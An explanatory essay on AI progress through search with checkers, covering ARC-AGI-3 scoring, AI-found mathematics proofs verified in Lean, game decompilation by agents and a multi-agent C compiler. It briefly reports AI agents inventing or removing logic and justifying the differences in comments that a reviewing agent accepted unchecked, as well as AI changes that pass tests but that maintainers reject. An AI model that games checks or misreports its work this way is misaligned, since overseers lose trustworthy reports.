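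Human performance can serve as a common scale. In July 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, proposed the *expenditure horizon*, the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as people who spend the same amount. An agent might make more progress than a programmer with a $100 budget but less with $10,000, because its progress slows down earlier. Its horizon lies between those two budgets. The measure stops being informative once agents beat people at every budget.

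### Chollet's argument about buying skill

Comparing models at the same inference budget does not account for what developers put into them beforehand. François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of general ability, because developers can produce that skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying practically unlimited training examples. A program that contains the answers to 100 puzzles will solve them all but fail the next one. A program that has practised on ten million similar puzzles will do better on the next one, but may fail when the type of puzzle changes. Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge and experience it started with.

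Chollet's measure requires more than competence. A system that reliably solves new tasks would still score low if it needed enormous amounts of practice to get there. One reply, raised in The Transcript Desk's interview, is that prior knowledge need not make a model worse at learning new things, so there may be no reason to penalize the model for it.

Chollet also published the first version of ARC-AGI, a test meant to prevent systems from scoring well simply through built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tasks require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Every task has its own rule, and the organisers keep the official test tasks secret.

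### From listing programs to reasoning models

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, reports that the winner of the first competition in 2020 solved about 20 percent of the secret tasks by brute force, searching through combinations of hand-written operations. This style of search dominated for three years. Such a program might try "rotate the grid, then recolour the largest object" and keep that rule if it reproduces all the example pairs. With 100 operations there are 100 million sequences of four and ten billion sequences of five, so searching for longer rules quickly becomes impractical.

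In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt used a language model in place of the list of operations. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, he had the model write about 8,000 Python programs for each task, used the example pairs to choose among them, and reached about 50 percent on a public set of tasks. The search was still massive, but the model's knowledge of programming made it far more likely to propose sensible rules.

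OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored higher that December. ARC Prize reported a score of 75.7 percent within a spending limit of $10,000 and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much compute. The extra compute roughly halved the failure rate, adding about 5 percentage points to the score for each tenfold increase. OpenAI had also trained this version on three quarters of the public training tasks, so inference compute was not the only cause of its high scores.

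Training compute alone had achieved little. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that language models without extended reasoning still did poorly on the first version of ARC-AGI in March 2026. But once models could reason, training on similar tasks became a powerful shortcut to high scores. A developer can have a model invent millions of new grid puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of the test, deliberately or not. As evidence, it cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to ARC-AGI's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours.

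The second version, from 2025, required longer chains of rules. The best competition entry that year reached 24 percent. In the 2026 competition, four teams passed 85 percent and the winner scored 91.25 percent, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

### A test that counts actions

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can take at most seven kinds of action. The player must work out what the actions do, what counts as winning, and how to win. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official evaluations and 55 private ones for the competition.

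The scoring penalises trial and error. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula for a completed level as

level score = (human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

where the number of human actions comes from people playing the game for the first time. If they need 20 actions, a model that needs 40 scores 25 percent and one that needs 200 scores 1 percent. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. The designers also checked that a million random actions would not complete any level after the first.

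However, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the score counts only actions in the game, not reasoning. A model that has worked out the rules can try a thousand plans in its reasoning without penalty and carry out the best one. The test therefore discourages blind search in the game but allows unlimited search within the model's picture of the game. That search helps only if the model has first built an accurate picture from a small number of actions.

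### From under 1 percent to 100

Leading models scored below 1 percent at the launch in March. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent on the standard setup in September. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 70.3 percent by November, according to results Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent, Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

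The squared formula may make the change look more sudden than it was. A model that finished every level would score 1 percent if it used ten times as many actions as people, and about 63 percent if it used 26 percent more. A low score can therefore mean either that a model failed to finish the levels or that it finished them but used many more actions than people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provides the most detailed evidence about the causes. It gives scores and total costs at several levels of reasoning effort.

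| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Cost | Adapted setup | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Greater reasoning effort raised the score on the standard setup by 24 points and cut the total cost by almost half. The model needed fewer actions when it reasoned more, so it made fewer calls and used fewer tokens overall. The improvement therefore came from more reasoning per action, not from a larger total budget.

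The setup mattered even more. The standard setup lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the adapted setup preserves its internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. At maximum effort, these changes added 36 points and reduced the cost by a third. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the surrounding software. That is fair for the last 36 points, but the model scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup. According to ARC Prize, the adaptation also only lets the model keep what it has worked out for itself. Running the March models with comparable memory would show how much of their failure was due to forgetting.

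On the standard setup, scores rose from under 1 percent to between 63 and 79 percent. These scores came from different models, so most of the rise probably comes from changes in the models, including their training. We cannot tell from the scores which changes were responsible. Developers may have improved reasoning in general, or they may have trained their models on thousands of similar games, which Chollet warns about. Systems built for the test can do well on it. Faisal reports that the winner of the 2026 competition scored 72.56 percent on the competition's private games with a program that runs offline.

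Astra's play does suggest some insight into the structure of the games. ARC Prize observed that it wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, called this impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but wrote that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is and expected problems with open-ended real-world tasks. When GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) noted that users were reporting failures elsewhere. *ARC-AGI-3* recommends that future secret test sets use games unlike any of the public ones, which would be a harder test of the ability.

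## Mathematics: search with a proof checker

Mathematicians can write a proof in a form that a computer checks line by line. The most popular program for this is Lean, which is also the language they write the proofs in. A Lean file states a theorem and gives an argument for it. A small part of the software, the *kernel*, checks that each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem that Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck". No researcher can check every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust.

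Search that uses Lean to check proofs avoids the limit that incomplete unit tests impose. Lean's false-positive rate is so close to zero that a proof it accepts is almost certainly valid, even if only one attempt in a million succeeds. Lean rejects the failed attempts, so they only waste compute.

### What Lean does not check

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone translating it into Lean leaves out the word "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean will accept a valid one-line disproof of a statement that is not Fermat's. A large search makes such slips more dangerous, because a model that tries thousands of approaches is likely to come across the easy proof or disproof that the slip allows.

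Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement, and the definitions it uses, with the original problem. This takes much less work than reading the proof. OpenAI's release of ten results in August 2026 ran to 249 pages, but *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, counts only twelve formal statements to compare. OpenAI's release also lists the axioms behind each result, since a proof could otherwise pass by assuming what it was supposed to prove. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a later OpenAI result about the Riemann zeta function. The proof takes 199 pages, but its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function in Lean's standard library.

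The checking software can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that made a bogus proof of the theorem appear to have been checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the first test version of 4.34 contains the fix. Checking a proof with a second, independently written kernel reduces this risk, because two such programs are unlikely to share a bug.

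Until recently, the main obstacle to using Lean was the work of translating proofs into it. In 2005, the computer scientists Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week to formalise. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, calls the process "excruciatingly tedious" and points out that AI systems now often produce the formal proof along with the ordinary one. This has made it practical to use a proof checker on research problems.

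### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for determining whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians call this a *singularity*. In September 2026, an OpenAI system proved that one can occur, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how.

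The effort began on 1 September, after OpenAI researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, the set that includes this question. They had started training a new model a few days earlier, and it was doing unusually well at mathematics. They set it to work on all the open prize problems and a few others. The system consisted of many *agents*, copies of the model that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group.

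The prize rules accept a proof of any of four statements. Under two of them, fluids always stay smooth, and under the other two, a breakdown can occur. The researchers gave the two pairs to separate groups of agents, so attempts to prove and refute smoothness ran at the same time.

The researchers also gave the agents some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that a singularity can form. The researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the major problems, so they moved agents to it from the other prize problems and put the Euler solution in the agents' prompts. They switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

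The researchers encouraged different groups of agents to try different approaches. They later used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect each group's most useful findings, and passed them on in new prompts. One group that received this guidance, with about 10,000 agents working at once, found the solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. By then the agents had written about 130 billion tokens on the problem and sent one another 2.7 million messages. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

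The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it shrinks. It spins ever faster, but its total energy stays finite. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force drives it. The prize rules allow such a force in the two theorems about breakdown but not in the two about smoothness. The result therefore meets the conditions of the prize but does not determine what happens to a fluid without an outside force. Lean could confirm the theorem, but people had to judge whether it answers the prize question.

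People also guided the search by choosing the problems, moving agents between them and passing findings from group to group. OpenAI did not report a run without these interventions, so it is unclear whether 10,000 agents would have found the proof on their own.

Earlier human mathematics contributed too. According to Scientific American, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had realised that the outside force alone might be enough to make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used this approach to solve the Euler problem with a force. OpenAI later learned that the rumour had been about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denied this, though Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method.

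By a rough calculation, most of the information in a long proof from the system probably came from the model's training, the literature and the researchers' prompts, rather than from the search. Choosing one of N equally likely candidates supplies log₂ N bits. If each of the 130 billion tokens had been a complete attempt at a proof, choosing the right one would have supplied about 37 bits, less than five characters of text. Checks on intermediate results can supply more, because each one is a further selection, but a long proof contains many thousands of bits.

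### What a solved problem costs

OpenAI executives said the Navier–Stokes proof cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Binder (2026) estimated the inference compute used for this and other AI solutions in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

| Work | Problems with data | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a problem | 9 | $110 |
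| Translating a solution into Lean | 49 | $940 |
| Solving Navier–Stokes | 1 | $2.7 million |

Navier–Stokes therefore took about 25,000 times as much compute as the average of the nine other problems. For ordinary problems, translating the solution into Lean seems to take several times as much compute as finding it. Binder warns that the figures are highly uncertain because AI companies publish little about the compute they use.

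OpenAI's next release suggests that the low figure is closer to normal. On 6 October 2026 the company published 372 results from the same line of models. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from one prompt to one agent. The zeta function result was an exception to the standard procedure and probably took much more compute.

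All these averages leave out failed attempts. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions for the ten results in August cost roughly $2,000 in total. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not mentioned how many other problems it had paid to attempt without finding a solution.

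In October the company did give such a number. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that it had posed about 4,000 problems, so about 9 percent led to a published result. OpenAI classed 63 percent of the results as full solutions, or about 6 percent of the problems posed. But the average of three hours covers only the problems that led to results.

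If a share q of the problems leads to a result, the full cost of each result is

cost of a success + cost of a failure × (1 − q)/q

With q at 9.3 percent, there are almost ten failures for every result. If every search costs $110, whether or not it succeeds, each result costs about $1,200 including the failures. A failed search may well cost more, because it tends to continue until the budget runs out. If failures cost five times as much as successes, each result costs about $5,500. These figures are only illustrative, since Binder's nine problems may not resemble OpenAI's 4,000.

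Even the higher figure is small compared with the cost of human research. Binder assumes that solving one of these problems would take a person at least as long as writing one paper, about 0.37 years of full-time work. That estimate also leaves out failures, such as the years mathematicians spend on problems they never solve.

The Navier–Stokes effort used about 300 billion tokens on all its problems, so more than half went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. Of those other problems, OpenAI's announcement reports a solution only to Euler. At the rate implied by Binder's estimate, the whole effort cost about $6 million. Willison calculated $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, but noted that the internal model's costs are unknown. Neither figure includes the cost of training.

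The compute used on solved problems is also a poor guide to how much unsolved ones need. When a model attempts thousands of problems, it first solves those it has a high chance of solving, as in repeated sampling. A problem that remains unsolved after three hours might need thirty hours or a different model.

Still, AI systems have solved far too many problems for luck to explain their success. Binder ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in paper titles and abstracts. In the six months to December 2026, 32 of the top 100 were solved, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Between 1975 and 2025, mathematicians had solved about 1 percent of the ranked problems each year. The 32 included the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved with internal Claude models in November. AI systems are therefore competent at research mathematics in the sense that we can expect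 them to solve many problems from a long list, but we can't yet count on them to prove one particular theorem.

### Many attempts or new ideas

In August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) whether language models succeed by trying a lot of things. He began by observing that they had solved most of the famous problems on their record by then by finding counterexamples. A counterexample is a single object that disproves a general claim, so it seems well suited to search, because one can keep guessing until a guess works.

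Gowers doubted that this was the whole explanation. Mathematicians look for objects with the right properties in almost all their work, including proofs of general theorems. Someone who wants to prove a statement by induction, for example, may have to look for a stronger statement that makes the induction work.

Gowers suggested that models have two more basic advantages. They know a lot of standard mathematics, and they are fast enough to make many unsuccessful attempts. He guessed that they would do best on problems that can be solved by trying many ideas, not necessarily new ones, until one works, and that humans would for now be better at finding surprising arguments by digging deeper into a problem. He had some evidence for this, because experts were often amazed by AI solutions at first but then realised that the approach was not very novel and that a suitable expert could have found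 it with a small hint.

Gowers thought models lacked a "nose", a sense of when an approach is getting somewhere and when to abandon it. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* describes his experience with GPT-5.6 Pro. The model would report that it had reduced a problem to a narrower one, which sounded promising at first, but after five such reductions there was no obvious progress.

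Gowers gave two reasons why models might not learn this sense from their training. Published proofs leave out dead ends, so there is little record of what mathematicians tried and abandoned. A system fast enough to try everything also has little need to learn what not to try, which is close to Achille and Soatto's argument about savants. His proposed remedy, which also resembles theirs, is to penalise a model for exploring too many dead ends.

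Later counts do not support the idea that models are especially good at counterexamples. Binder found that explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI solutions to his top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the solutions that people found over the previous decade. Disproofs of all kinds made up about a third of each group. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21 percent. Gowers had expected his remarks to become outdated quickly.

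These counts are weak evidence for or against his broader guess, because a model can also prove a general theorem by trying many standard ideas. Testing the guess would require knowing how many approaches the model tried for each solution, but OpenAI published summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the October results.

The amount of compute used provides some indirect evidence of insight. Leech and colleagues estimate that the average result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. If one serious attempt takes 100,000 tokens, that allows 10 to 200 attempts. This leaves room for luck, but it is a tiny number compared with the number of possible proofs. A model that succeeds in so few attempts must start with ideas fairly close to a solution, which is a form of insight even if none of the ideas are new.

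At least one of the October proofs does seem to contain a new idea. It established the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find an approximate answer even slightly better than a standard method gives. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first impressions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. Proofs in this area often use a *code*, a redundant way of writing information that lets a test detect errors by reading only a few places. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction. This code differs from the long code and the short code, the two she would have recognised.

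Her description is hard to reconcile with the view that models only recombine standard arguments. It does not show how the model found the code, which might have been its first idea or the last of several hundred. Moshkovitz also thinks there may be another proof with a more natural code.

### Searches built on a human idea

Gowers said he would be convinced that models had overcome this weakness if one found a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. A *cap set* is a collection of points in a grid, with three possible values for each coordinate, in which no three points lie on a line. The card game Set is the four-dimensional version, and the largest collection of cards without a valid triple has 20 of the 81 cards. Mathematicians want to construct large cap sets and to prove that none can exceed a certain size. The 2016 proof used polynomials to establish a much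 lower limit on their size, an approach Gowers had never considered trying.

Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch in 2023 and used it on the other half of the problem, constructing large cap sets. Eight dimensions contain 6,561 points and about 10^1975 possible collections of them, too many to try. The researchers wrote a program that adds points one at a time in order of priority and skips any point that would complete a line. They used FunSearch only to find the priority rule. A language model proposed rules in an evolutionary search that scored each one by the size of the cap set it built. After roughly a million candidates, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, up from the previous record of 496.

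FunSearch relied on a score that improves gradually. Lean does not provide one, because it rejects a proof with even one missing step, so the developers considered FunSearch unsuitable for finding proofs. But the rules it found were short programs that people could read. In a related problem, the researchers noticed that a successful rule treated the coordinates symmetrically. They restricted the search to symmetrical solutions, which are far fewer, and improved another record.

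In 2025, Google DeepMind tried the system's successor, AlphaEvolve, on more than 50 open problems. The company reported that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in about 20 percent.

The search for elliptic curves of high rank depends even more clearly on a human idea. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form

y² = x³ + ax + b

The *rank* of an elliptic curve is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its solutions in fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. The mathematician Noam Elkies found one of rank at least 28 in 2006, and that record stood until 2024, when he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29. Candidates are easy to generate, and a computer can verify that the solutions found are independent.

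In August 2026, Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within a few days. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that their prompt was relatively simple, but that both knew the field well. Others joined in, and the searchers have found only three curves of rank at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives an estimate from one of them, Samuel Li, that they have examined about 10^19 curves.

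All the new curves came from a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006, which involves slicing a particular geometric surface in the right way. For decades, his was the only surface known to be useful for this, until Li began finding others in August. Computation has therefore taken an existing idea further, but the record has stopped at 32. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and two of the mathematicians involved told Quanta Magazine that they had seen no sign of the new idea needed to settle the question. A larger search may find a curve of rank 33, but no finite number of examples can prove that there is no limit.

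### A proof by exhaustion

In some problems, a computer can rule out every possibility. One example is whether the whole numbers from 1 to some limit can each be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third, such as 3, 4 and 5.

In 2016, the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c² are all the same colour. They proved that this is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. There are about 10^2355 ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, so their program could not try them all. But a few choices can rule out an enormous number of colourings. If 3 and 4 are red, for example, 5 must be blue, which affects every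 other triple that contains 5. The researchers divided the problem into about a million cases, chosen so that each would be easy to finish. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of about 200 terabytes, which a separate program checked.

This is the closest of these examples to brute force, and because it covered every case, it gives a guarantee that sampling cannot. The method worked only because there were finitely many cases and they could be reduced to a number small enough to check. A statement about every smooth fluid flow covers infinitely many cases, so proving it requires a general argument.

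The proof also does not explain why the limit is 7,825. A short explanation may exist, as it does for the pigeons and holes, but the search was not designed to find one.

### The complaint that machine proofs do not explain

Some mathematicians object that such proofs miss the purpose of mathematics. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) begins with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston, who held that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. TechSpot reports that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. They were worried about human understanding, which a search can fail to provide even when it finds a correct proof in very few attempts.

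Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper, one of those released in October, so badly written that she thought it impossible to read without AI help. It applied earlier work without explaining how this was possible despite known obstacles, and many of its citations were irrelevant or confusing. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that it appeared humans had so far understood almost none of the 372 results.

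Aaronson agrees that human understanding should remain central, but rejects the conclusion that AI companies should leave open problems alone. He argues that anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, and that reserving problems for mathematicians serves their careers more than the public. He expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in the papers could use them to do many new things, some of them practical, so even a proof that nobody yet understands could lead to further work.

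AI systems can help with that work. Moshkovitz asked GPT-6 Astra what properties the new construction in the Unique Games proof has, and it assembled an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. She wrote that there was a lot to learn from the proof. How much people can learn probably depends on the form of the result. FunSearch's rules were short enough for researchers to notice and use a symmetry, but nobody can read 200 terabytes of colour assignments.

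Other proofs can use a theorem before anyone understands why it is true. Leech and colleagues report that four other papers in OpenAI's release cite the zeta function result. Another paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, and the proof depends on two other new results in the release. An error in one paper can spread to those that rely on it, which makes the checker more important. Four days after the release, 42 percent of the results had complete Lean proofs. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others.

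## Software and scientific research: search with partial checks

Few programs come with a proof that they work. Programmers usually test a program on a limited number of inputs and infer that it will behave properly on the rest. The value of searching for a program therefore depends on how much of the intended behaviour the tests cover. The tests can be very thorough when a correct program already exists and the search only has to reproduce it.

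### Rebuilding a program from its machine code

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into the machine code that a computer runs. *Decompilation* reverses this. In *matching decompilation*, the new source code must compile to exactly the same bytes as the original program. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that the task suits AI agents because each attempt clearly passes or fails, and the agents can keep trying for hours without a person grading their work.

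One 2026 project began without this check and added it later. Maurice Heumann and several collaborators spent three months using agents to decompile a first-person shooter, which *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* (Tom's Hardware) identifies as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 (2009). According to Heumann's *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (2026), three agents rewrote functions during the first month while a fourth reviewed their work. They rewrote about 80 percent of the game, which could start, show its main menu and load maps.

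The new code was easy to read, but much of it was wrong. The agents had used the wrong data types, invented some logic and removed other logic as unnecessary. They had also replaced simple memory reads with table lookups that were orders of magnitude slower. The reviewing agent could consult the original game, but the team also wanted to modernise the game and had never defined which differences counted as errors. When a worker justified a difference in a comment, the reviewer tended to accept the justification without checking it.

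The team then switched to comparing bytes. They compiled each function with the original tools and compared the result with the finished game, according to CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Code Verification* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that by October, 99 percent of the game's functions were present and 83 percent matched the original byte for byte. Heumann had by then announced that the game was fully playable. Heumann estimates that the project used 600 to 700 billion tokens, which would cost about €1,200 with subscriptions or $200,000 to $250,000 without them.

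A function that matches will behave like the original, so this check almost never accepts incorrect code. But it rejects some correct code, because two functions can do the same thing with different bytes. The 16 percent of functions that were present but did not match may include many that work.

Weaker checks leave many more errors. CodeReport Global cites an April 2026 paper on decompiled code. With methods that checked only whether the code would compile, it compiled 99 to 100 percent of the time, but only 32 to 42 percent of the programs ran correctly. Letting the system see what happened when its code ran raised the share that ran correctly to between 43 and 50 percent.

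Even with an exact check, a search gets less far when the functions are harder. Willison describes a project on the Nintendo 64 game Snowboard Kids 2 where the matched share rose from 20 to 25 percent in about ten weeks, then to 45 percent in the next two weeks, after the developer started running Claude Code unattended on the simplest remaining functions. That rate may not continue, since the harder functions come last. *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* reports that an AI pipeline matched 74 percent of the functions in a benchmark but 51 percent of those in a whole Game Boy Advance game, whose functions were unusually large.

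Using a model that proposes better solutions can help more than making additional attempts. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a set of challenges in understanding compiled programs.

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |

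If all the challenges had been equally hard for Sol, it would have solved 96 percent of them within four attempts. Evidently, it kept failing on the same ones. Astra solved more challenges in one attempt than Sol did in four.

These successes also build on human work. Volunteers had spent five or six years on many of the games that AI recently helped to finish, according to TechSpot. In July 2026 the computer scientist Zion Basque released Kuna, a decompiler that a language model wrote almost entirely. The model studied examples on which Kuna did worse than existing decompilers and revised the code by trial and error (Basque 2026, *Kuna*). Kuna now reconstructs the control flow (the order of branches and loops) perfectly in 44.4 percent of functions, compared with 45.7 percent for the industry standard, IDA Pro. The model also reimplemented more than 20 features that researchers had spent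 years designing for another decompiler, angr. Because the model had working examples of their ideas to learn from, its success shows that search can reproduce insights quickly, but not that search would have found them unaided.

The hobbyist site decomp.dev closed in October because AI had overwhelmed its community. According to *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026), its administrator acknowledged that AI could greatly speed up decompilation with enough guidance and review. But the administrator complained that people were rushing to release barely functional versions of games while others were still doing the careful work. A version that runs may satisfy someone who wants to release it first, even if most of its code has never passed a comparison with the original.

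### A C compiler written by 16 agents

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, starting without any source code or machine code to copy. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, reports that the project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. They had no internet access, although their training had presumably taught them a great deal about compilers.

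Each agent repeatedly chose a task, worked on it and added the result to the shared code. Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests, because the agents would otherwise have solved the wrong problem. The tests came from existing compiler test suites and open-source programs, and Carlini added new ones after seeing the agents' mistakes. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini set up automatic tests that ran on every change.

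This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests, since each agent could work on a different failure. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling the kernel was a single enormous test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. Each test compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest, which were the majority, with GCC. If the kernel failed to run, the fault had to involve the selected files, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling some of them with GCC instead. For example, if one file in 1,000 is faulty and each test halves the remaining candidates, ten tests are enough to find it. This let the agents fix different files at the same time. Some pairs of files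 worked separately but failed together, so Carlini added another method to find those.

The result was a compiler of 100,000 lines that could build a working Linux for three types of processor. It passed 99 percent of most compiler test suites and compiled large programs such as the database PostgreSQL. Several defects remained:

- It could not produce compact enough code for an early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, so it called GCC for that stage. Its own version took up over 60 kilobytes, and the limit was 32.
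- Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable, so the demonstration used GCC's.
- It failed to build some projects and could not yet replace an ordinary compiler.
- Programs it compiled with all optimisations on ran less efficiently than those GCC compiled with optimisations off.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these but did not fully succeed, because fixes kept breaking working features. The tests could detect this damage, but the agents still had to find a fix that didn't cause it. The model's ability mattered as well as the tests. Opus 4.5, an earlier model, could write a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

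Carlini also judged the code reasonable but far below what an expert would write. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, was generally impressed when he reviewed it. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, concludes from the review that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates implementation. Test suites hardly measure these qualities. For an unfamiliar kind of program with no test suites and nothing like GCC to compare against, developers would also have to create the checks themselves.

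### Changes that pass the tests but that maintainers reject

Most programming consists of changing existing software, and the people who maintain it care about more than whether its tests pass. METR measured the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The study used SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real issues from open-source projects, with unit tests to check the solutions. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each change.

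The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They would have accepted only 68 percent of these, which indicates how much such judgements vary. The researchers therefore divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 68 percent, so that a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate scored 50 percent. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when tests did.

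The maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons: some did not solve the problem, some broke code elsewhere, and some were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could catch the first two kinds of error. More attempts against the same tests would do little about the third, because the tests do not distinguish clear code from confusing code.

The study does not show that the models were unable to write acceptable changes, because the models had one attempt and no feedback from maintainers, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. The maintainers also worked without the automatic tools they normally use. Newer models may do better, and the evidence on whether the gap was growing or shrinking was weak.

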